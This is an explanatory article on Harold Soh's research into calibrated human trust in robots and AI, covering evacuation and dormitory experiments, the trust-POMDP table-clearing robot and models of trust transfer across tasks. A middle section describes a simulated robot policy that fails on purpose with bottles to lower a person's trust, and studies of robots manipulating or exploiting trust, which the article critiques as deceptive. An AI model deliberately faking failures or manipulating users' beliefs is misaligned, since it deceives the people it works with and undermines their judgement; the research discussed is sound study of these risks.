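# Harold Soh on calibrated trust in robots and AI

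## What Soh means by calibrated trust, and why too much trust is a risk

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches how well the machine performs, how safe it is and whether it pursues the right goals. Psychologists and engineers developed the idea while studying autopilots and factory controls, where operators could err by refusing to use equipment that worked or by failing to monitor equipment that needed watching. Harold Soh, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS), has applied the idea to robots and AI systems. He argues that designers should aim for the right amount of trust, which is often less than the most they could get.

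Soh is an associate professor and leads the Collaborative Learning and Adaptive Robots (CLeAR) group. His NUS Computing staff page, *Harold SOH Soon Hong*, also lists him as director of the Computing Horizons Office and associate director of the NUS AI Lab. He earned his doctorate at Imperial College London in 2014 with work on assistive robots, and as a student there he helped build smart wheelchairs for children with disabilities.

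Soh's thesis is that "well-calibrated trust leads to a beneficial long-term collaboration" between people and robots, as he said in NUS Computing's feature *Humans, Robots, and the Trust that binds them* (2020). He called his programme "mutual trust calibration", because a robot also has to judge when to rely on a person. In a research review, which the CLeAR Lab announced in September 2020, Soh and Bing Cai Kok warned that maximising a user's trust may not lead to good outcomes. In a later podcast interview, Discovering Academia's *Harold Soh*, he said that a robot should be able to do what people think it can, and should also be "aligned in terms of the values that it's trying to optimize". The episode came out on 5 April 2024 but was probably recorded in 2023, since Soh mentions having just attended the robotics conference ICRA, which in 2024 did not meet until May.

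### Trust and trustworthiness

Soh distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. Trustworthiness is a property of the robot, such as a guarantee about its performance or safety. Trust is a property of the person, which he describes in the interview as "our willingness to put ourselves at risk" based on what we expect the robot to do. The two may not match. A person who trusts a robot more than its trustworthiness warrants overtrusts it, and a person who trusts it less undertrusts it. Low trust can be appropriate. Soh says he would not trust any existing robot to look after his two young children, which is good calibration by his own standard.

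Kok and Soh found no agreed definition of trust in the literature. Other researchers had treated it as a belief, an attitude, a feeling, a willingness or the act of relying on something. They built their own definition from three claims. The first is that trust arises only where there is uncertainty and vulnerability, so nobody needs to trust a robot whose failure would do no harm. The second is that trust is a "multidimensional latent variable", meaning a quantity with several components that nobody can observe directly. The third is that trust links the past to the present, because earlier events shape a person's trust, which then shapes their decision whether to rely on the robot. Suppose a household robot drops a cup on Monday and its owner washes the plates by hand on Tuesday. An observer can see both events but has to infer the loss of trust that connects them.

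They chose this definition because a latent variable fits directly into the probabilistic models a robot can use to estimate a person's trust and plan around it. The components include trust in the robot's capability and trust in its intention, both of which Soh's group had already examined in a 2019 study.

Behaviour can be a misleading measure of trust. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner et al., 2018) describes an online maze in which people could use a robot as a guide and earn a bonus of up to one dollar for exiting quickly. After a bad guide, participants tended to report less trust, yet decisions to follow the robot in the next round fell by only 30%, because many thought a poor guide was better than none, according to their comments. A robot that inferred trust directly from their reliance would have overestimated it.

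### An older aim

The aim of calibrating trust predates Soh's work by decades. In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir wrote about how people should calibrate their trust in decision aids, and she later studied operators' trust in automated plant. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley introduced the terms "misuse" and "disuse", which Kok and Soh use for the results of overtrust and undertrust. John Lee and Katrina See included the goal in the title of their 2004 review, *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) quotes Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help a person reach their goals. Kok and Soh keep uncertainty and vulnerability in their definition but replace the attitude with a variable that a computer can estimate.

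Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used wording very close to Soh's four years before his review. According to Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016), she said that "increasing a user's trust in the system is not the right goal" and asked for methods that help people calibrate their trust instead. She was commenting on a project with Xi Jessie Yang and Katja Hölttä-Otto. In one of its experiments, participants memorised a series of images and then picked them out from a pool of similar ones, with advice from an automated aid whose reliability varied between participants. They tended to undertrust highly reliable aids and overtrust highly unreliable ones, though their calibration improved with practice.

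Both errors appeared in one simple task, and experience alone reduced them. Soh's group also had the robot help by estimating how much a person trusts it and choosing its actions accordingly.

### When people trust a robot too much

Kok and Soh's review includes an experiment with a staged fire. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it make mistakes. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer completed a survey and read a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway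 with artificial smoke until the alarm went off. The volunteer then opened the door to find the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway they had both come in through.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The researchers then tried worse failures on other volunteers. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, it pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. Across 42 people, Wagner et al. count 27 of 29 who followed the robot or stood beside it after a failure, and 13 of 13 who followed it when it had made no mistake.

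It is harder to say how much of this was trust. Kok and Soh write that people willingly ignored the emergency exit sign, but Wagner, who helped run the study, and his co-authors report that many participants never noticed the sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. People who do not know they have a choice are not weighing a risk, and Wagner et al. concede that the situation may not have met the conditions for trust. Some participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Afterwards, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it, but the researchers suspect that they inferred this from what they had just done. The same team's earlier simulations had also produced the opposite result. In an online maze presented as an emergency, people chose to follow the robot half as often after a single failure.

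The safety concern remains despite these doubts, because it is about reliance. With smoke in the hallway, people relied on a robot that had just failed in front of them to lead them out, and in a real fire their reasons for doing so would not have protected them. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports similar obedience in a larger experiment with 112 subjects, where 95.28% of participants followed the robot after a smoke alarm. However, that robot offered to lead people to a real though less familiar exit, so following it was not necessarily a mistake.

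Booth and colleagues tested whether trust in a robot could become a security risk. A hidden operator controlled a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors warned residents against admitting strangers, and students had received an email about thieves who got in this way less than a week before. Of the people on their own, 3 of 16 let the robot in, but 10 of 14 groups did. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 lone residents let it in.

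The first of those figures means that 13 of 16 people refused a plain robot when they were alone. People helped more often when they were in a group or the robot had a plausible errand, and both conditions help human intruders too. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 exercise in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, 13 helped it anyway. This does not seem to be overtrust in Soh's sense, because people who suspect a bomb do not believe the robot is safe. They may have complied out of politeness or because they did not take their own suspicion seriously.

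In both experiments, people relied on a robot that had done nothing to earn their trust. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a robot earn trust first and then exploit it. Their humanoid robot, iCub, asked participants private questions of the kind that fraudsters use, gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and finally urged them to gamble the money they had won. Participants tended to disclose the information and to gamble. Because the robot's clues were good, participants had misjudged its purpose rather than its competence, and no record of successful performance would have warned them.

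Soh's favourite example of overtrust is drivers who fall asleep in their Teslas with the Autopilot on. He gave it in the 2020 feature and returned to it in the podcast without naming the brand. These cars need a driver who keeps watching, but some owners treat them as though they did not. Accidents follow, the public decides that the technology is unreliable, and trust "takes a massive hit". On this account, overtrust is dangerous and eventually self-defeating, because it drives people away from machines that would have been useful within their limits.

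Soh offers no figures for the second half of that cycle, and the evacuation study shows that a failure does not always reduce reliance. His account and that finding may be compatible, because someone who reads about a crash has time to think and can decide not to buy the car, whereas someone in a smoky corridor must decide quickly, with an alarm ringing and a robot in front of them.

### Undertrust, and the case of USAir Flight 1016

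Kok and Soh open their review with a plane crash that they attribute to too little trust. On 2 July 1994, USAir Flight 1016 crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, and 37 people died. They say a ground system gave the air traffic controller three warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in wind velocity that can destabilise an aircraft. The controller distrusted the system and passed on only one warning, which never reached the plane. They suggest the crash might not have happened if the controller had trusted the system.

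The official investigators told it differently. The accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, NTSB's *Flight Into Terrain During Missed Approach, USAir Flight 1016* (1994), concerns a DC-9 that flew into a microburst, a violent downdraught from a storm, while abandoning its landing. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the contributing factors:

- Air traffic control had no procedure that required the controller to display weather radar information and pass it to the crew.
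- The tower supervisor failed to make sure that all controllers knew of the wind shear alerts and were reporting them.
- USAir had not done enough to make its crews follow standard procedures.
- The software logic of the aircraft's own wind shear warning system was inadequate.

A controller's distrust of the alerts is not among them. The claim that no warning got through also looks doubtful. Flight Safety Australia's *Whichever way you slice it* reports that at 18:41:05, about a minute and a half before impact, the crew received a transmission mentioning a wind shear alert at the airport's north-east boundary. They did not hear another alert that went out to all aircraft. The cockpit system gave no warning, according to Code7700, an aviation website citing the NTSB report.

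Flight 1016 is therefore a better example of ineffective warnings than of undertrust. NUS Computing's feature on Soh describes another accident, in which seven US destroyers were wrecked at Honda Point, California, in 1923 and 23 sailors died, after a navigator preferred dead reckoning to the new technique of radio direction-finding. This fits the idea of undertrust better, but it is still one man's decision seen in hindsight. The image-recognition experiment is stronger evidence than either accident, because Yang and Hölttä-Otto knew exactly how reliable each aid was and could compare people's trust with that reliability.

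### Planning around something hidden

To help calibrate a person's trust, a robot has to act on that trust even though it cannot observe it directly. An earlier model that Kok and Soh credit, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), estimated a person's trust in real time from their interaction with a robot. To choose actions based on such an estimate, Soh and his colleagues used the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard mathematical model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden.

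Watering a houseplant is a problem of this kind. The plant's health depends on how wet the soil is around the roots, which the owner cannot see. The owner can see the leaves, but leaves droop for more than one reason. Each day the owner can water the plant, leave it alone, or push a finger into the soil. Watering changes the moisture, while the finger test only gives the owner better information about it and dirties their hand. The aim is to keep the plant healthy for months, so an action that achieves nothing today may still be the right one.

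The owner has a belief about the moisture, not certain knowledge, and expresses it as a probability that changes with every observation. Say the owner starts out thinking the roots are equally likely to be dry or wet. Leaves droop on 80% of days when the roots are dry and on 30% of days when they are wet. If the leaves droop this morning, the probability of dry roots rises to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. Solving a POMDP means finding a rule that gives the best action for every possible belief, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that tomorrow's moisture depends only on today's moisture and today's action, so earlier events matter only through their effect on today.

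In the model that Soh and his colleagues published in 2018, the robot cannot observe a person's trust directly, so it infers it from their behaviour, above all whether they step in to stop the robot. When the robot attempts a risky task, the person's response shows how much they trust it, and the robot's success or failure changes that trust for the next attempt.

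## 2018: a robot that manages a person's trust while clearing a table

Min Chen, Stefanos Nikolaidis, Soh, David Hsu and Siddhartha Srinivasa tried their model, the trust-POMDP, on a task in which a person and a robot arm clear three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person can either let it continue or intervene and move the object themselves. *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration* (2018) presented the model with a robot that never failed. A longer paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), added robot failures, and *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* published a revised version of it in 2020.

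### A hidden score from 1 to 7

The model describes each moment of the task by two things. One is the state of the table, which the robot can see. The other is the person's trust, written θ, a whole number from 1 to 7 that the robot cannot see. On each turn the robot chooses an object, the person sees where the arm is heading and decides whether to intervene, and the outcome changes their trust:

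θ(next) ~ N(α·θ(now) + β, σ²)

In this linear-Gaussian model, the new trust score comes from a normal distribution whose mean is a straight-line function of the old score. The numbers α, β and σ depend on the outcome, so a broken glass can affect trust differently from a dropped bottle. Suppose that α is 0.8 and β is 1.8 after some success. A person at 2 then moves to 3.4 on average, a gain of 1.4, while a person at 6 moves to 6.6, a gain of only 0.6. Since the model allows only whole numbers, the researchers calculated the probability of each score from 1 to 7 and rescaled these to add up to one.

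They estimated the real values from 222 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, saw the outcome and answered four questions by Bonnie Muir about how much they trusted the robot. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed the same or dipped slightly when the person intervened. People who trusted the robot most lost the most trust when it failed.

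A further pair of equations turns trust into behaviour. The person's belief b that the robot will succeed with a particular object rises with trust, and the chance that they stay put rises with what they expect to gain from doing so:

b = S(γ·θ + η)

P(stay put) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

S is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The values of γ and η for each type of object come from the data.

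The robot keeps a probability for each of the seven trust scores and revises it after every turn. If the person stops the arm on its way to the glass, low scores become more probable. For each belief, an algorithm called SARSOP finds the action with the highest expected total reward for the team, with later rewards slightly discounted. The robot gets no reward for trust itself, so it builds, ignores or reduces trust depending on which brings the team more reward. Chen and colleagues estimate that the method can handle about nine objects. With more than that, the robot would have to plan only from its current belief.

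### The wine glass

The rewards reflect how much each object matters and how bad it would be to drop it.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stays put, robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person stays put, robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a person believes the robot will succeed with probability b, leaving the glass to it has an expected reward of 3b − 9(1 − b), or 12b − 9. Intervening has a reward of 0, so staying put is better only if b is above 0.75. The threshold for the can is two thirds. Bottles have no threshold because a failure carries no penalty, which makes them a low-risk way to build trust.

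In the model, a person becomes gradually more likely to leave the glass to the robot as their belief that it will succeed increases. The probability is 5% at a belief of 0.5, 50% at 0.75 and 86% at 0.9, so a moderate change in trust can determine who moves the glass. The same formula works badly for bottles. It predicts that even a person certain of success would let the robot take a bottle only 73% of the time, but the real participants generally let it do so even when their trust was low.

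If the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten, staying put has an average reward of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8. A person who believes the robot will probably succeed will mistakenly stay put, and the team would do better if that person trusted the robot less.

This assumes that trust helps predict what people do. To test that, Chen and colleagues fitted a second model without trust, in which a person's belief about each object never changes. The observed choices were about 21 times as probable under the model with trust (log-likelihood −153.37) as under the one without it (−156.40). But the trust model describes belief with two numbers per object instead of one, and a more flexible model nearly always fits better. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for this, would subtract three from the trust model's log-likelihood for its three extra numbers, cancelling almost the whole gain.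 The recorded choices are therefore only weak evidence that the robot needs a trust score.

### What happened when people worked with the robot

The researchers then compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" robot that planned without considering trust. The myopic robot started with the most valuable object, the glass, then moved the can and then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot typically moved the three bottles first, then the can, and the glass last. Online participants watched videos, while laboratory participants sat with a real robot arm and could press a button to stop it. Participants rated their trust throughout, but the robot relied on its own estimate of their trust instead of these ratings.

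| Trust-POMDP robot compared with myopic robot | Online, 201 people | Real robot, 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Test of difference in team reward | F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (difference in standard deviations) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

Teams with the trust-POMDP robot earned more in both settings because people stopped it less often. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in the laboratory because online participants watched a video instead of a real robot, and some were not paying full attention. Each laboratory group had only ten people, so the exact size of the effect there is uncertain.

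The trust-POMDP robot did better than the myopic one, but average trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. The researchers explain this partly by a primacy effect, in which early successes raise trust more than later ones. People more often stopped the myopic robot from moving the glass, but when they let it try, its success came early and impressed them more. The trust-POMDP robot reached for the glass after trust had already grown. When the researchers added the primacy effect to the model, the robot's plan changed to moving the can second, when a success would raise trust more.

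There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The robot that earned more also handled easy things first, and a robot with a fixed list could have done the same without estimating anyone's trust. The experiments didn't include such a robot for comparison. More importantly for Soh's thesis, the researchers had both robots always succeed, to simplify the analysis. When a robot never fails, every intervention is unnecessary and people can't trust it too much, so calibrating trust is the same as maximising it. The experiments therefore could not show which is the better goal.

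### When the robot is likely to drop the glass

To separate the two goals, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of failing with the glass. They first computed its best plan without letting it fail on purpose. That plan was to start with the glass, while trust was low and the person was likely to step in.

They next allowed the robot to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. In the new plan, the robot reaches for the fish can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person intervenes, trust is already low and the robot can go on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that the person is likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

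A robot that maximised trust would instead go for the glass at once, because a wary person would probably intervene and never see it fail. Even if the person did not intervene, an early failure would reduce trust less than a failure after trust had grown.

Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the reward-maximising robot averaged −1.36 and the trust-maximising robot −1.65. The published version gives −1.33 and −1.67. Either way, the difference is statistically significant, but with 20,000 runs a small difference easily can be, and the effect size is only 0.1.

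This comparison supports Soh's claim that the most trust is not always the right amount, but only within the robot's own model. The runs used simulated partners instead of people, and these partners behaved exactly as the model predicted, so a policy designed to earn the most reward was bound to earn at least as much as any other. The simulation shows that seeking the most reward and seeking the most trust can lead to different behaviour, and it measures the gap, which was small.

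The cheaper bottles also matter. Failing with three of them sacrifices 0.9 points at the reduced reward and 3 points at the original one. Since leaving the glass to the robot costs 7.8 on average, the failures pay for themselves if they make the person about 12 percentage points less likely to stay put. With the original rewards, they would have to make a difference of about 38 points. (This rough sum ignores the discount and assumes the person would have left the bottles to the robot.)

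Both averages are below zero, the score the team would have earned if the person had cleared the whole table alone. If the robot had been able to persuade the person to take the glass, and had then succeeded with everything else, the team would have earned 2.9. That is a best case, but it suggests that clear communication would have improved the score far more than the choice between the two policies did.

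NUS Computing's 2020 feature wrongly describes the deliberate failures as part of an experiment with participants, in which the robot tested each person with the fish can and then fumbled the bottles if they trusted it. According to the published paper, the robot always succeeded in both human experiments, and the policy with deliberate failures ran only in simulation. Some of the videos used to collect data for the model showed people the robot failing, but it did not choose those failures in response to their trust. The abstract makes this mistake easy to make because it mentions the 201 and 20 participants and then reports that in "our studies" the robot sometimes failed intentionally.

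### The objection to failing on purpose

A robot that pretends to be clumsy is deceiving its partner. In the feature, Soh warned that intentional failures "can have costs and be viewed as deceptive", and said they needed careful thought before use. Chen and colleagues also assume in their model that human teammates will not expect the robot to deceive them. A person who discovered the practice would have reason to ignore the robot's next failure, even if it was real.

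It is also doubtful that the policy calibrates trust. The robot can move bottles well, but it drops them to give the person a false belief about its ability with bottles, so that they will act correctly when it comes to the glass. This leaves the person's trust in the robot with bottles less well calibrated than before. When a single score represents trust in everything, the change looks like an improvement because the score falls towards the level the glass warrants.

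A defender could answer that nobody wants a broken glass and that the person would approve of the result, but this defence relies on the robot and the person having the same goal. The model assumes they do by giving them a single reward. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) drops this assumption and concludes that a robot with a different objective can exploit a person's trust.

Shared rewards do not rule out manipulation either. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) reports simulations in which a robot planned its actions around a person who used reverse psychology when trust was low. The robot learned to "manipulate" that person deliberately, but adding a reward for gaining trust could prevent this. This result counts against concluding from the table-clearing simulation that a robot should be rewarded only for performance.

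Deliberate failure may not even have the intended effect. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* describes how trust drops quickly after errors and then either becomes better calibrated or falls too far, into undertrust. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, participants reported less trust after a block without errors and then, to the researchers' surprise, more trust after the robot failed. People can also keep relying on a robot after losing trust in it, as the evacuation experiments suggested. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, cite a study in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it less trustworthy.

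In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest human test of the dropped bottle. They showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. An operator secretly controlled the arm and staged its failures. Before and after each video, people bet two dollars either on the robot or on a coin toss and said how confident they were, which gave a score from −5 to 5. The score fell by 3.40 on average when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, but barely changed when the robot threw away a reusable thermos by mistake. Of the people who saw the thermos mistake, 42% thought the robot had succeeded.

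So a clumsy failure with a bottle does make people doubt a robot, at least when it is about to try the same task again. The trust-POMDP's plan also requires them to doubt it with a wine glass, which the experiment did not test. After two successes, though, average confidence was higher than before the failure, and 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. To keep trust low over weeks of good performance, a robot might have to fail repeatedly.

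### Telling people instead

Chen and colleagues used failures partly because their arm could not speak. They also doubted that speech would be enough. They thought that once a Tesla had driven itself well for thousands of miles, its driver might ignore the warning to keep their hands on the wheel. This is a fair objection to a warning that people hear once, but a weaker one to a warning that comes at the moment of risk, when the robot is reaching for the glass.

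A robot can show its limits without pretending. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend movements that express what the robot cannot do, plain statements of how reliable it is, and first sessions in which new owners see situations where it is likely to fail. In these sessions, people still learn from watching failures, but the failures are real and concern the task that people need to be careful about.

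A machine can also ask for help when it is likely to be wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate, one of which assessed its own ability better. In the first round of the experiment, people overrelied and underrelied less on the classifier with better self-assessment, and reported about 34% more trust in it. That round had eight participants, so the result is only a promising sign.

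The most direct recent test of adapting to high trust used an on-screen AI adviser rather than a robot. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), lay people answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's recommendation, decided whether to change their answer, learned the correct one and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

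The researchers then had the adviser give reasons why its recommendation might be wrong whenever a person's trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23% and improved decision accuracy by 8 to 20%. Giving such reasons every time helped less, which supports Soh's idea that a machine should adjust to the person's current trust. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance. For people with low trust, the researchers tried showing a message that the AI was thinking when it was doing no extra reasoning, but this did not help.

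These methods made high trust less harmful to people's decisions without a staged mistake. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using a model of trust to misrepresent what the AI believes, and want designers to tell users that the system is modelling their trust. A table-clearing robot could follow both rules by warning the person about the glass.

However, people in that study told the adviser how much they trusted it after every question. When the researchers instead tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, as the trust-POMDP does, their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. None of their methods detected high or low trust with an F1 score above 0.5 out of 1 (F1 counts both false alarms and missed cases). A robot with estimates that poor would often warn people who were already careful and say nothing to those about to trust it too much.

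## 2018 to 2020: why a single trust score is not enough

The trust-POMDP represented each person's trust as a single score that applied to every object on the table. But someone who has watched a robot pick up a bottle has learned a lot about whether it can pick up a can, less about whether it can pick up a wine glass, and almost nothing about whether it can cross a crowded room. Soh's group tested whether people's trust varies between tasks in this way, and then whether it depends on what they think the robot is trying to do.

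### How trust passes from one task to another

For *The Transfer of Human Trust in Robot Capabilities across Tasks* (2018), Soh, Shu and colleagues recruited 32 people on a university campus, with an average age of 24. They watched a Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot, working in a laboratory that resembled a studio apartment. They also rode in a simulated self-driving car through a virtual reality headset. Each machine had twelve possible tasks. The Fetch's tasks were picking up and placing objects or navigating the room, and the car's were parking or manoeuvres such as merging into a lane.

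Participants first sorted the tasks by type and difficulty. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot to succeed at three of them, watched it attempt two tasks from one group, and rated the three again. Some people saw two successes and others saw two failures. The researchers chose mild failures, such as missing the object or driving to the wrong place, because a severe one might have destroyed trust in the robot on every task.

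For household tasks, trust ratings within a category differed by an average of 0.28 points, compared with 1.78 points across categories. The driving tasks showed the same pattern. Watching the robot also changed people's trust in tasks they had not seen it do. The change was larger for tasks in the same category, but trust in the other category changed too. One woman who had seen the robot handle a plastic bottle trusted it with a can of chips because the shapes were similar.

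People who saw the robot succeed at a difficult task also tended to trust it with easier ones, while success at an easy task did less for trust in difficult ones. In the driving simulation, trust in the task people had watched differed by 1.25 points from trust in an easier task and by 2.43 points from trust in a harder one. For the household tasks, the paper gives 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, which contradicts its conclusion. This is probably a misprint, since a later summary by the group, *Trust Dynamics and Transfer across Human-Robot Interaction Tasks* (2019), repeats the conclusion for both machines. After failures, distrust seemed to transfer more readily to harder tasks, but the result was not statistically significant.

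Participants also answered Muir's general questions about trust. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same type and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category. A general score therefore predicts people's trust much less well when the robot starts a different kind of work.

The main pattern is more convincing because it appeared with two very different machines, although the same 32 people rated both. Sorting the tasks beforehand may have encouraged them to rate by category, and the difficulty result depends on about 15 people for each machine. Participants also had nothing to lose if the robot failed, and Kok and Soh later adopted a definition of trust that requires vulnerability. Under that definition, the ratings measure belief in the robot's competence more than trust.

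A larger experiment, which also measured people's decisions, has since found that beliefs about an AI system's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and the system had a different fixed accuracy for each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. This can cause overtrust, because a system that corrects grammar well may still plan trips badly.

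### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues replaced the single score with a function that gives any task a trust value between 0 and 1. Each success or failure the person sees can change the whole function, so it can affect trust in many tasks by different amounts.

The robot needs a way to tell which tasks are alike. The researchers took a short English description of each task and used an existing method to turn each word into a list of 50 numbers, with similar lists for words that have related uses. They averaged the lists for each description, and their models learned to place the tasks in a smaller "psychological task space", where similar tasks lie close together. Although the models received no labels for category or difficulty, the hybrid model described below put tasks of the same type near each other.

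Their Bayesian model assumes that people update their beliefs about a robot by Bayes' rule, as the houseplant owner did. A Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating an unknown function, spreads the effect of each observation to other tasks. In this model, the strength of the connection between two tasks depends on the distance d between them:

k = e^(−d²)

Tasks half a unit apart have a connection of 0.78, so a success at one is strong evidence about the other. At two units the connection is only 0.02. But distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why trust transfers more readily from hard tasks to easy ones than the reverse. The researchers therefore started the model with imaginary successes and failures to represent an average person's prior expectations of robots. New evidence has to outweigh those expectations, and trust starts lower for difficult tasks.

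The neural model learns from data how people change their trust, without assuming that they follow Bayes' rule. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, condenses what the person has seen into a list of numbers θ. If z is the list representing a task, then:

trust = S(θ·z)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. S again turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. A third, hybrid model keeps the Bayesian update and adds a correction from a small neural network. Soh describes all three models in a plain-language account, CLeAR NUS's *If you knew a robot could navigate around obstacles*, and names the hybrid as the best.

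The researchers tested the models on people and tasks left out of the training data. They compared the models with a single score that changed after each success or failure, much like the one in the trust-POMDP, and with a score that never changed. The table gives the average error on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New tasks, household | New tasks, driving |
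|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |
| Neural | 0.173 | 0.175 | 0.166 | 0.174 |
| Bayesian, with imaginary observations | 0.161 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.186 |
| Single changing score | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
| Constant score | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |

The hybrid's error was 13% to 27% lower than the single changing score's, with the largest gains on new tasks. The improvement is useful, but an error of 0.16 is still about one point on the original seven-point scale. In every column, letting a single score change over time reduced the error more than the hybrid's further step of letting trust vary by task.

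The models also depend heavily on how people word a task. One model predicts that a person who has seen the robot avoid obstacles but fail to pick up a lemon will have trust of 0.86 in its ability to go to the table and 0.61 in its ability to pick up a banana. The same model predicts trust of 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the word lists contain no information about physical limits.

The hybrid's neural correction was sometimes large even when the Bayesian update was close to zero, so Soh and colleagues concluded that trust is not purely Bayesian. Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but only about half as far. A robot that assumed its partner was perfectly Bayesian would therefore overestimate how quickly a few successes or failures would correct that person's trust.

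Even a perfect function of this kind would cover only trust in the robot's capability. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five tasks. Their desire to approve its actions averaged 4.65 for drafting an email and 2.50 for a recommendation they could ignore. The researchers attribute the difference to students' discomfort with the agent taking irreversible actions without permission. A student could think the agent equally good at both tasks and still want to check the email.

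### What the robot is trying to do

A passenger may believe that a self-driving car can handle heavy traffic but worry that it will break safety rules to arrive sooner. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, used this example to distinguish trust in a robot's capability from trust in its intention. They tested the distinction in an online game with 400 people and a simulated drone. They told half the participants that they were working with a robot and the other half that another player would direct the drone, but the same software made the choices for both groups. The results below come from the 200 people in the robot group unless otherwise stated.

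In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations, which differed in their weather and number of targets. The capable version succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable version succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or storms. Each version could be cautious or risk-seeking, depending on the value of α in a formula for how much it valued an outcome worth n points:

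U(n) = (1 − e^(−αn)) / α

The cautious drone had an α of 0.8 and the risk-seeking drone an α of −0.2. If one location offers 3 points for certain and the other offers a 50% chance of 5, the risk-seeking drone takes the gamble, even though it averages only 2.5 points. For that drone, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.30, against 4.11 for the safe choice. The cautious drone takes the safe choice, which has a utility of 1.14 for it, against 0.61 for the gamble.

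Participants saw where they could send the drone, said which location they preferred and predicted which one it would choose. They could then let it decide or give up points to take control. After five searches in which they saw the results, they made similar decisions in a mapping task and a fire-fighting task without seeing the results. High scorers had a chance of winning an extra $10.

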